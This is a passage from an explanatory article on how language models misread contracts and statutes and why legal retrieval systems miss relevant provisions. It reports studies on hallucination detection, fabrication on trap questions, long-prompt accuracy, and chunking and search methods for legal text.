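| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% |

The first column is reassuring for anyone who pastes in a contract and asks about it straight away. The second is less reassuring for a user in a similar situation to the one tested, who asks what notice period is usual, gets "30 days", and only then pastes in her contract. The comparison between the columns is imperfect because the later prompt also announced a disagreement, which may have made the models more cautious. DeepSeek V3's figure is low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer in about a quarter of its replies in the second condition.

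Instructions had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, and all five followed the document almost every time. When told instead to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they followed the document between 6% and 71% of the time. It is therefore safer to ask "What does this contract provide?" than "How much notice must I give?", which doesn't specify a source. However, these documents were only one sentence long, and a 40-page agreement is much harder to follow.

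Law may also be harder for models than film credits because it changes. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that models are least likely to follow the text they are given on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind was a better predictor of this than the fact's popularity. A likely reason is that the training text contains several versions of such facts. Jeripity Venkata found no similar effect from how often editors had revised a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, but those questions concerned facts that rarely change, unlike court fees, tax thresholds and filing deadlines. If the first finding carries over to law, models may be least likely to follow the current text of the provisions that legislatures amend most often.

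### Copying and recall inside the model

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier words to a running internal state, and a feed-forward network then adds more. The model predicts the next word from this state. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that earlier research suggests feed-forward layers hold most of the facts learned in training. In the contract example, attention heads would carry "45" forward from the clause, while feed-forward layers would push the prediction toward "30".

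Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure this contest in Llama-2-7B, a small open model. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked hallucinations in answers based on supplied texts, and computed two scores for each word of an answer:

- The external context score measures use of the document. For each attention head, it takes the tenth of the document's tokens that the head attends to most and compares their average internal representation with that of the word in the answer.
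- The parametric knowledge score measures what a feed-forward layer adds. It compares the model's predictions for the next word just before the layer with its predictions just after.

Hallucinated answers had lower context scores in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and higher parametric scores in its later layers. The most relevant heads tended to be "copying heads", which carry words forward from the prompt. These heads had usually attended to the right passage, but the model lost the information before it finished the answer. Sun and colleagues found that adding noise to the copying heads, or amplifying the later feed-forward layers, disturbed the model's predictions of truthful answers more than doing the same to other parts.

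They turned the two scores into a hallucination detector, which adds up the scores from the relevant parts of the model:

> hallucination score = α · (parametric knowledge) − β · (external context)

The weights α and β are positive, so the detector treats an answer as more suspicious the more the model recalls and the less it copies. On RAGTruth, the detector had an AUC of about 0.73 to 0.75 for Llama-2-7B. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

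Much of that success may be an artifact of how RAGTruth combines tasks. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, point out that its three tasks have very different hallucination rates. When Llama-2-7B turned structured data into prose, 86% of its responses contained hallucinations, against 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. A rule that marks every structured-data response as hallucinated, and no others, has an AUC of 0.71. On question answering alone, ReDeEP's AUC was 0.64. With settings tuned on RAGTruth, its AUC on another dataset was 0.50.

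The same mixture of tasks also weakens the evidence for the mechanism. Sun and colleagues compared hallucinated and truthful answers across all of the tasks, so some of the differences they found may be differences between tasks. Their interventions don't have this problem, but they show only that copying heads help produce truthful answers, not that failures of these heads explain most hallucinations.

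Other findings complicate the idea that recall causes these departures. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied two small Llama models that wrote reports from up to 15 documents and cited a source for each sentence. Feed-forward activity was stronger when the citation was correct. Dassen and colleagues suggest that memory can corroborate what the model reads, which is plausible when the document and the training text agree. In the smaller model, the contributions of attention and feed-forward layers pointed in similar directions when a citation was correct. In the larger one, the most accurate detector showed the opposite pattern. That detector had an AUC of 0.74, against 0.54 for the paper's version of ReDeEP, but only a third of the citations it flagged were wrong.

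The parts of a model don't keep fixed roles either. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) identified the attention heads that did most to promote the document's answer when a bare sentence contradicted the model's memory. When a coherent passage made the same claim, half of those heads promoted memory instead. The mechanism that controls the choice may still be fairly simple. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes work by Minder and colleagues, who trained models to choose between prompt and memory and found a single direction in one layer that shifts the model between the two.

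Fouilhé and colleagues found that the two answers separate clearly only in the second half of a model's layers, so the conflict remains unresolved until then. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models have internal signals of such conflicts but use them poorly, and proposes feeding similar signals back to the model as a remedy. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found that models often answer questions despite internal signs that they cannot.

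Newer detectors try to make ReDeEP's approach more practical. *InterpDetect* (2025) reports that signals from a model with 0.6 billion parameters can also be used to detect hallucinations in larger models. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) has a separate open model read the finished answer, which removes the need for access to the internals of the model that wrote it. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that ReDeEP's memory use grows with the square of the text's length, which would make it hard to use on long contracts.

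There is good evidence that copying and recall compete, but researchers can look this closely only at open models, and most of those they examined are small. It is not known which parts of a leading commercial model determine whether it answers "45" or "30".

### When the documents contain no answer

If a contract has no notice clause, a model asked about notice has nothing to copy and should say that the clause is missing. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest test of this, which used 172 billion tokens to test 35 open models with 1 to 480 billion parameters.

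The study uses RIKER, a method that Roig (2025) introduced in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. RIKER starts with the answers, whereas most tests start with documents and pay people to work out the answers. A program fills a database with invented facts and then uses templates to write documents from them. For a set of leases, the database records the parties, dates and amounts, and which clauses each lease contains or lacks. No model has seen the documents in training, since the facts are invented. Because the answer to every question is known in advance, software can grade the replies without a human or another model as judge.

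The questions are of three types. Some ask for a fact in one document, such as the rent under a particular lease. Others require a model to combine documents, for example to add up the rents that one landlord receives. The rest are traps. Some traps ask about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, so they are a kind of false-premise question. Others ask about an optional detail that a particular document omits, like the question about interest under a lease with no term on interest.

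The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model answers anyway. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting explained below. All 35 models worked with about 32,000 tokens of documents, or very roughly 24,000 English words; 26 could also handle 128,000 tokens, and 11 could handle 200,000. The table gives results for seven of the models, each at its best temperature for each measure.

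| Model | Facts found, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 32,000 | Fabrication, 128,000 | Fabrication, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 12.4% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.2% | 6.4% | 7.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% | 30.6% | Not tested |
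| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, the median model invented answers to about 25% of the trap questions. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate, 1.19%, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%.

None of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens kept its fabrication rate below 10%. But four of the five models that had stayed below 10% at 128,000 tokens were not among those 11, so the result doesn't show that every model of the time fabricated this often with so much text.

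All these figures are also optimistic, because Roig chose each model's best temperature after seeing the results. A company that deploys a model rarely knows that setting in advance.

### Finding facts and resisting invention

Llama 3.1 70B found 90% of the facts in the documents. It also answered 53% of the trap questions at the temperature that gave its best overall accuracy, and still 49.5% at the temperature where it fabricated least. GLM 4.5 Air was about as good at finding facts but answered only 3.4% of the trap questions. The two models would have scored almost equally on a test without trap questions.

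The two abilities differ because finding a rent requires a model to locate a matching passage and copy from it, while resisting a trap requires it to recognize that even the best match doesn't answer the question, and then decline to answer. A model that never declines loses no points on questions whose answers are always in the text, which is the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

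A model's size did not reliably predict how often it fabricated. In the Llama 3.1 family, at 32,000 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model fabricated 40% of the time, the 70-billion model about 50%, and the 405-billion model about 27%. Differences between families were larger and more consistent, so Roig suggests that training determines how well a model resists fabrication. This is plausible, but the study compared finished models and did not vary their training.

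### Why temperature zero is not a cure

Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses each word. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely word. Businesses often set it to zero, hoping for more factual answers.

Roig compared temperatures in 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them, but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53%. The differences were usually small, which suggests that temperature has little effect on fabrication and that businesses have no good reason to raise it. Setting the temperature to zero removes randomness, which helps only if the model's most likely answer is right. If that answer is "30 days" and the document says otherwise, the model will tend to give the wrong answer every time, and the consistency may make it look more reliable than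 it is.

Setting the temperature to zero also causes problems with long prompts, because a model that starts repeating itself has no random variation to break the loop. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14% of its answers at temperature zero and 2% at temperature one. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the failure rates were 2.6% and 0.05%.

Hardware made little difference to overall accuracy, which differed by less than one percentage point between Nvidia and AMD chips for the seven models compared in detail. But at 32,000 tokens and temperature zero, DeepSeek V3.1 had a fabrication rate of 14.4% on AMD chips and 6.4% on Nvidia chips. Roig suspects that different versions of the software running the model caused the difference. If so, a routine software update could double a system's fabrication rate without any change to the model.

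### What the Roig figures leave out

RIKER's documents are synthetic and in English, and their text is more regular than what lawyers write because it comes from templates. Real leases have amendments, cross-references and clauses that only partly answer a question. Roig claims only that success on RIKER is necessary for success on real documents, not that it is sufficient.

Because the facts are invented, they also mostly avoid conflict with what a model learned in training. No model has learned the rent that a fictional tenant pays. A model asked about a real statute may answer with what it learned about other statutes, and these fabrication rates do not measure that risk.

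The study did not test the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that many businesses use. The open models it tested date from around Christmas 2025, so its results are a baseline for that generation rather than an estimate for the best models of late 2026. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI systems to businesses, but the automatic grading reduces the room for bias. No one has replicated the findings with a different method. Roig has promised to release the raw outputs so that others can check them.

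### Long prompts and the position of a clause

Models do not use every part of a long prompt equally well. The best-known evidence is *Lost in the Middle*, in which Nelson Liu and colleagues showed that models had trouble using information in the middle of a long context. Those models are now several generations old, but Tang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models still struggle to use very long inputs reliably, even when their context windows hold a million tokens.

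In a contract, a model would therefore be more likely to miss an exception on page 30 of 60 than the same exception on the first page. Missing it can reverse the answer, as Koreeda and Manning's contracts show.

Position still matters in some newer models. Fouilhé and colleagues placed an altered fact before, within or after unrelated text, and report that where they placed it could change the outcome by tens of percentage points in a single model. The unrelated text itself also affected the answers. In Pythia-2.8B, putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the altered fact and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, similar text lowered that share by up to 39 points. These models have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

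A popular way to test models on long prompts is to hide a single odd fact, the "needle", in a long unrelated text. Roig objects that the needle is easy to find because it does not belong there. A notice clause looks like the clauses around it, and one contract may have separate notice periods for termination, rent increases and breach. Good scores on needle tests are therefore weak evidence that a model will handle contracts well. In a stricter test called NeedleChain, every passage is necessary for the answer, and models with almost perfect needle scores do poorly on it.

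Of the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens in the 2026 study, 25 had lower overall accuracy at the longer length. The median drop across all 26 was about 10 percentage points. The exception was a very weak model that scored below 30% at both lengths. Accuracy fell most on questions that required several documents. A landlord's question about which of 200 leases allow subletting would be one example. Qwen3 Coder 480B still found 82% of individual facts at 200,000 tokens, but its accuracy on questions that combined documents fell from 93% to 61%.

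Longer prompts in this study contain more leases, all written from similar templates, so a model has more chances to take a figure from the wrong one. The results therefore do not show how much of the drop comes from length and how much from confusion between leases. They also do not show where in the prompt the missed facts were. The drop may be smaller or larger for a single long contract.

### Misreading a short text

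Some errors occur even when the prompt is short and doesn't conflict with the model's memory. *BLT* (2023) tested "basic legal text" tasks that lawyers and paralegals do every day, such as finding which provision of a statute contains certain words, or finding the text in a contract that another lawyer has cited. The tasks were meant to be easy enough for someone without legal expertise to score at or near 100%, but models did much worse. In one example, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, could not return line 7 of a 15-line deposition transcript.

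The model has memorized nothing that conflicts with line 7 of a transcript. It can still struggle to find the line because a line number gives only a position, and models are much better at finding text by its meaning. Answering a question about "clause 12(2)" also requires finding text by position, and a model that miscounts paragraphs can quote the right words with the wrong reference. Working through a transcript line by line might help, just as spelling out a word helped DeepSeek-R1 count its letters.

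After additional training on *BLT*'s tasks, a model improved on them and on a more complex legal task, so at least part of the weakness came from too little training of this kind.

The leading models of late 2026 may no longer fail on 15 lines, as GPT-4o did. The best open models in Roig's tests found about 98% of individual facts in texts of 32,000 tokens, far longer than that transcript. But those questions identified a fact by its content, such as the rent in a named tenant's lease, and did not ask for a numbered line or paragraph. A high score on them is good evidence that a model can find the notice clause, but weaker evidence that it will cite the right paragraph.

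## Why is it hard to retrieve the right legal text?

A model can misread a clause that is already in its prompt. A research tool that covers thousands of statutes also has to find the clause, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can lose it at every step of the search. Take two sections of an invented Deposits Act:

> 14. The landlord shall return the deposit within 14 days after the tenancy ends.
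>
> 31. Sections 12 to 18 do not apply to a person who occupies part of a dwelling in which the owner resides.

A lodger asks, "I rent a room in my landlord's house. How soon must she return my deposit?" Because of section 31, the 14-day deadline does not protect the lodger, and the Act sets no other deadline.

### From a question to a prompt

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts each document into chunks. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of characters, often about 500, even mid-sentence. A recursive splitter tries to cut at paragraph breaks first, then at sentence ends and spaces. With either method, sections 14 and 31 will probably land in different chunks, and neither chunk may include the name of the Act. Some systems repeat a little text on both sides of each cut, as *LLMs for LLMs* (2025) proposes. This repairs sentences split by a cut, but it can't connect provisions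 17 sections apart. Larger chunks keep more context together but bring more irrelevant text into the prompt.

The system then builds an index of the chunks, which can record each chunk's source, jurisdiction and dates in force. If the index omits these, later steps can tell a repealed section from a current one only by its wording.

When a question arrives, the system scores the chunks against it. The standard formula for keyword search is BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza set out in 2009. For a question *Q* and a chunk *D*, it adds up a score for each word *q* in the question:

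> score(*D*, *Q*) = Σ IDF(*q*) · f(*q*, *D*) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(*q*, *D*) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |*D*| / avgdl)]

- f(*q*, *D*) is the number of times the word appears in the chunk. The constant k₁, often 1.2, makes each repetition count for less. In a chunk of average length, one occurrence multiplies the word's weight by 1, two by about 1.4 and ten by about 2.
- |*D*| is the length of the chunk and avgdl is the average length. The constant b, often 0.75, sets how heavily the formula penalizes long chunks, which contain more words by chance.
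- IDF(*q*), the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. A common version is ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of chunks and *n* is the number that contain the word.

Suppose the collection has 1,000 chunks, of which 800 contain "landlord" and 10 contain "deposit". "Deposit" then has a weight of 4.56 and "landlord" only 0.22. Section 14 contains "landlord", "deposit" and "return", so it scores highly. Section 31 shares only "a" and "in" with the question, so its score is close to zero.

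Embedding search can match texts that use different words. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system usually compares the question's vector **q** with a chunk's vector **d** by the cosine of the angle between them:

> similarity = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

Embedding search might connect "a room in my landlord's house" with "part of a dwelling in which the owner resides". But section 31 mentions neither deposits nor deadlines, so many provisions that do mention deposits could still rank above it. A single vector can also lose details, so two clauses that differ only in a section number or the word "not" can have very similar vectors.

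Neither keyword search nor embedding search is always better. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) compared the keyword method BM25 with the embedding model E5 on EU data protection law and a national civil code. On both, BM25 led to fewer answers with unsupported claims when GPT-5 wrote the answers, but E5 led to fewer when GPT-4 wrote them.

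Many systems therefore combine the keyword and embedding rankings. In reciprocal rank fusion, a chunk's score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the two rankings. A chunk that ranks first by keywords and 40th by embeddings scores 0.0264, slightly less than the 0.0286 for a chunk that ranks tenth in both. An exact match on a section number can thus rank below a chunk that is only vaguely relevant by both measures.

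A reranker may then reorder the best few dozen chunks. It processes the question and a chunk together, which is more precise than comparing two vectors but too slow for a whole collection. It can't add back a chunk that the earlier search missed.

Finally, the system puts the top few chunks into the prompt with the question. For the lodger, these chunks include section 14 but not section 31, and the model answers, "Within 14 days after your tenancy ends (section 14)." This answer is wrong about the statute, but the chunk fully supports it and the citation is to a real and relevant provision. Software that compared the answer with the retrieved text would find no error.

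### What makes legal text difficult

A provision can be misleading on its own because of definitions and cross-references, as well as exceptions. Definitions are usually at the start of a statute or contract and change the meaning of ordinary words many pages later. Other provisions depend on a cross-reference, such as "subject to section 167", and a chunk that includes those words but not section 167 contains only part of the rule.

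Relevance in law also depends on facts that are not in the text. Magesh and colleagues point out that a provision with similar wording may not apply in another place or period, or may apply only under special conditions. For example, all fifty states may have similar provisions on unemployment benefits, and similar wording does not identify the one that governs a claim in Ohio.

Dates make retrieval harder still, because a provision can remain in the code after it has stopped applying. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested STARA, a Stanford system for searching statutes, on unemployment insurance law. STARA answered that Michigan "uses a weekly wage method" to calculate benefits. The formula it cited is still in the Michigan code but applies only to benefit years that began before October 1, 2000.

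*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) separates three questions: what the text was on a given date, whether it was in force then, and whether it applied to events on that date. The Michigan formula shows why the third question is separate. The law in force at the time of the events usually governs, even if a legislature amended it before the lawsuit. But *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) notes exceptions where a newer provision covers earlier events, such as to fill a gap in the old law or to better protect someone's rights.

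A single lawsuit can require sources from two periods. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues, 2025) explains that in malpractice cases, Japanese courts assess a doctor's negligence using medical knowledge at the time of the treatment, but decide whether the treatment caused the harm using the latest knowledge available when the hearings close. A system that always retrieves the newest source would therefore use research that did not exist at the time of the treatment to assess negligence.

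Search scores also don't reflect the legal rank of an authority. A statute normally overrides a conflicting regulation, and a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it, but an agency leaflet in plain English may match a tenant's question better than either. Searching only the highest-ranking texts can miss the answer, because they may leave the details to lower-ranking ones. STARA searched only statutes, so it could not find the rules on part-time work in Utah, Oregon and Nevada, which are in regulations or policy documents.

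A search of case law can return overruled decisions. When a court overrules a case, the text of the old opinion stays the same, and so do its BM25 score and its vector. Relevant cases can also be hard to find because their facts may be very different from those in the question. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) gives the example of *Donoghue v Stevenson*, about a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposed snail in it. Courts around the world cite it for legal principles in cases that have nothing to do with snails or ginger beer.

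### Finding the right contract

Contracts cause the opposite difficulty, since thousands of them contain nearly the same clauses. *LegalBench-RAG* (Pipitone and Houir Alami, 2024) tests retrieval with 6,858 questions on 714 documents, which total almost 80 million characters and come from four existing collections of non-disclosure agreements, commercial contracts, merger agreements and privacy policies. Each question describes one document and asks about its contents, and the correct answer is the exact range of characters that lawyers or other experts had marked as relevant. Recall is the share of those characters that the search finds, and precision is the share of the retrieved characters that are relevant.

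Pipitone and Houir Alami ran their experiments on a smaller version with 776 questions and 72 documents. With a recursive splitter and an OpenAI embedding model, they got these results:

| Documents | Recall, top 8 chunks | Recall, top 64 chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy policies | 42.4% | 84.2% |
| Commercial contracts | 31.7% | 74.7% |
| Non-disclosure agreements | 25.0% | 61.7% |
| Merger agreements | 6.2% | 28.3% |
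| Average | 26.3% | 62.2% |

Adding a general-purpose reranker slightly lowered the average for the top eight chunks, to 24.3%. Pipitone and Houir Alami suggest that the reranker was a poor match for legal text. They conclude that recursive splitting works better than fixed-length splitting, but their tables show higher recall for fixed-length splitting, and several averages in the fixed-length table don't match the figures they summarize. The paper therefore doesn't establish which splitting method is better.

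Butler and Butler object that most of these questions are trivial, because they only ask whether a contract contains a certain kind of clause. If so, the low scores are more worrying.

In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) used the same benchmark to measure "document-level retrieval mismatch", the share of retrieved chunks that come from the wrong document. For non-disclosure agreements, in a pool of 362 documents, this share was over 95%, even though every question named the agreement it was about. A 500-character chunk from the middle of an agreement often names neither party, so the search has little to connect it with the question.

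To reduce the mismatch, Reuter and colleagues had a language model summarize each document in about 150 characters, then put the summary at the start of every chunk. This roughly halved the mismatch and improved recall and precision. Summaries that followed instructions from legal experts, with details such as the contract's term and governing law, did no better overall than generic ones. The researchers suspect that the extra detail either suits too few questions or overloads a small embedding model.

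In one example, the question was whether an agreement with the company Evelozcity lets the recipient independently develop similar information. Without summaries, the top result was the title of another company's agreement. With generic summaries, the top result was the relevant exception in the Evelozcity agreement, item (d) of a list, which covers information that the recipient's side develops without having seen the confidential material.

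The retrieved chunk omitted the list's opening words, under which the recipient's obligations "shall not apply" to the listed information. Without them, a reader can't tell whether item (d) describes what the recipient may do or must not do. Summaries identify the right document, but they don't rejoin a split clause.

If the user has opened the agreement, searching only that file is a simpler way to avoid retrieving text from the wrong document. Summaries are more useful when the question describes the document. Reuter and colleagues tested only the search, so their results don't show how much the summaries would improve the final answers.

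### When the question and the law use different words

The questions in LegalBench-RAG use much the same vocabulary as the contracts. People with a legal problem usually describe what happened to them, and someone has to work out which rule that involves. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, built two tests of this harder task:

- Bar Exam QA has about 3,000 multiple-choice questions from US bar exams and practice exams. Each gives an invented set of facts, and the search must find a passage that explains the relevant rule among about 857,000 passages.
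- Housing Statute QA has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about eviction and housing law in US states and territories. Legal researchers had already recorded the statutes that answer them, and the full collection has about 1.8 million statutes.

The table shows how often the top ten results included the relevant text. It also includes Natural Questions, a general test based on web searches, for comparison.

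| Test | BM25 | E5-large-v2 (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|
| Bar Exam QA | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Housing Statute QA, all listed statutes required | 18.3% | 24.4% |
| Housing Statute QA, one listed statute enough | 40.8% | 50.6% |
| Natural Questions | 40.4% | 68.7% |

Housing Statute QA has two rows because some listed statutes may not be relevant to a particular yes-or-no question, so the true figure is between the two. The search covered only statutes from the right state, but the embedding model still found none of the listed statutes for about half of the questions.

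The bar exam figures probably exaggerate the problem. Courts restate common rules in many opinions, so a search that misses the labeled passage may find another that is just as good. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, confirms that automatic scoring penalizes systems for finding relevant but unlabeled documents, and argues that experts should judge the results.

Zheng and colleagues improved the search by having GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, identify the legal issue in each question and guess which rules might apply. They then added this text to the query. The share of bar exam questions with the right passage in the top ten results rose by 6 percentage points for BM25 and 9 for E5-large-v2. For housing law questions, the gains were 10 and 2 points, respectively. The largest embedding model they tested, which was already better at this task, did not improve.

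In the lodger's case, this method might add "exemptions for owner-occupied homes" to the query and so retrieve section 31. It uses the model's parametric knowledge, but only to guide the search.

Better retrieval did not always produce better answers. Llama 3 8B, a small model, gained only about 20 points even when it received the ideal passage, so finding that passage 10% more often could add only about 2 points. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, retrieved statutes raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 23.5 points, to 71.7%. But it still scored 68.5% when it received GPT-3.5's guess at the law instead of a statute. Accuracy on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a system found the right law.

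Butler and Butler (2026) tested retrieval and answers together, using newer models. They wrote 100 questions about a criminal law guide that judges use in Victoria, Australia, avoiding the wording of the relevant passages. They then combined three embedding models with two language models.

| Embedding model | Right passage retrieved | Correct answers (average of both language models) |
|---|---|---|
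| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 94.0% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 76.5% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 74.0% |

The choice of language model made much less difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 82.3% correct answers and GPT-5.2 averaged 80.7%. Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval limits how well many legal RAG systems can perform. However, they work for Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2, and the gap may be different on a test designed by someone else. The limit is also not strict, since systems that retrieved the right passage about half the time still answered about three quarters of the questions correctly. Other passages may have covered the same point, or the models may have learned the law in training.

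### Splitting along sections and following references

A natural remedy is to split a statute where its drafters divided it. *StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026) keeps each section whole unless it is very long, and begins each chunk with its place in the document, such as "GDPR > Chapter II > Article 6". If the section refers to other provisions, it also adds a 200-character summary of up to three of them.

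This method put the right section among the top five results for 86% of 3,730 questions about Thai financial law written by other researchers, compared with 59% for chunks cut by size. On 501 questions about India's Code of Criminal Procedure, the figure rose from 56% to 80%. Singh and colleagues produced the Indian questions themselves with AI help. Some of these questions quote section numbers, which makes the right chunk easy to find when every chunk starts with its section number. The paper also has an unfilled "X" where it should report how often an independent annotator agreed with their labels.

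StrucChunk's most striking result, a doubling of recall on LegalBench-RAG, mostly reflects longer chunks. With eight chunks, StrucChunk found 48.2% of the relevant text and the ordinary method found 23.6%, but StrucChunk's precision was about half as high, so it retrieved several times as much text. With 32 chunks, the ordinary method found 43.6% at almost the same precision as StrucChunk with eight, so StrucChunk's gain per character retrieved is small.

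The added cross-references also made little difference, improving results by 2.3% on the Thai questions that involved them. They would not help the lodger, because section 14 does not refer to section 31. Section 31 contains the exception and refers back to the rule, but only as part of "Sections 12 to 18", so the number 14 never appears. A useful system would have to expand every range into individual sections and attach each exception to all the rules it limits.

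STARA adds definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each section, and a language model then judges whether the section is relevant. Afane and colleagues tested it on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 states, using a survey by US Department of Labor attorneys as the answer key. STARA scored 83%, while the best standard RAG system in an earlier study had scored 66% or 70% (the paper gives both figures).

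The attorneys had also missed some provisions. Of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 turned out to be correct, which raised its accuracy to 92%. Afane and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop STARA, did not check the other systems' errors as thoroughly, so the fair comparison uses STARA's original 83%. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the added context, because STARA also has a language model read far more provisions than an ordinary system would. STARA takes about 3.3 hours to survey all 50 states on one question, or 50 minutes with four tasks running at once.

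To save time, STARA first discards provisions that contain none of a set of chosen keywords. Some states phrase their rules unusually, and the filter apparently removed relevant provisions before they reached the model. Of STARA's 69 missed findings, 24 came from two questions where the wording varies between states.

### Filtering by date and later history

The index can store the period in which each version of a provision was in force, so that the search skips versions that were not in force on the relevant date. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, did this for all versions of 16 major Chinese statutes. Their system, LegalSearch-R1, extracts a date from the question, discards provisions that were not in force then, and ranks the others.

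One test question concerns an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004. Under the law at the time, a recorded will could not override a notarized one, but the Civil Code of 2021 changed this. The system with the filter retrieved the old law and answered correctly, while the systems without it applied the new code and reached the opposite result.

When asked to recite an article as it stood in a given year, LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the official wording. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model answering without looking anything up, scored 63.3. This is a strong result for storing old versions, but it doesn't show how much the date filter helped, because only LegalSearch-R1 could search the stored versions. On general legal knowledge, LegalSearch-R1 scored 50.0%, below DeepSeek's 62.5%.

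A date filter also works only if the system chooses the right date. If it uses the date of the lawsuit instead of the date of the events, it will discard the correct version. In a malpractice case like those Ishihara and colleagues describe, filtering by a single date would exclude sources that the court needs. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) proposes storing the law as a network that links each provision to its versions, its parent provisions and the acts that changed it. A system could use such a network to answer these questions more exactly, but someone has to build it and keep it up to date.

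For case law, lawyers have citators, such as Shepard's and KeyCite, which record how later courts have treated each decision. A search system could use them to exclude or flag overruled cases. None of these benchmarks measures how much that helps, and it would not catch every error. For example, Lexis+ AI cited a case that relied on the overruled *Casey* standard, and checking only the cited case would not have revealed this. The system would also have to check the precedents on which that case relies, and whether a later court rejected the relevant point or only another part of the decision.

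### Repeated searches and whole documents

A single search has to find the right text from the words of the original question. An agent, a model that chooses what to look up next, can read the first results and search again. After finding section 14, it could search for exemptions that apply to lodgers, or open the Act's table of contents and find section 31. LegalSearch-R1 works this way. In the inheritance dispute, it found through a web search that the rule on notarized wills had changed, then looked up the exact text in its collection of statutes.

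Agents may not run the right follow-up search. Fan and colleagues compared LegalSearch-R1 with other search agents built on the same model and trained on the same legal data. On the main tests, the other agents each included a date in only 97 to 227 queries, compared with 502 for LegalSearch-R1. They had trained LegalSearch-R1 with rewards for correct answers to questions from many periods, and its use of dates increased during training.

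The most direct way to avoid chunking errors is to put the whole document in the prompt. At roughly four characters per token, the average non-disclosure agreement in LegalBench-RAG has about 2,700 tokens, the average commercial contract 14,000 and the average merger agreement 88,000. Current models can read any of these at once. A model given the whole Deposits Act would at least receive section 31, although models become less accurate as prompts grow longer.

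The full benchmark, however, has about 20 million tokens, and a national collection of statutes and cases has far more, so a system still has to choose which documents to include. Reading the whole Act also doesn't help if the exception is in another statute or a later court decision. Reuter and colleagues mention whole-document prompts as an alternative to chunking but did not test them. These prompts seem safer for questions about a single contract or statute when the text fits comfortably. For questions about the law in general, a system could retrieve documents and read each one in full. It would then see section 14 and section 31 together, but the text would not show that the Act had since been repealed.

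## How often do legal question-answering systems give unsupported answers?

Published rates of unsupported legal answers range from about 1% to more than 80%. Newer models mostly do better than older ones, but much of the spread comes from what researchers count. Some count invented citations, some count unsupported claims, and some count answers with any error, which are much more common than invented citations. The task matters too, because a model that answers from memory makes different mistakes from one that searches a legal database first.

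### Answering from memory

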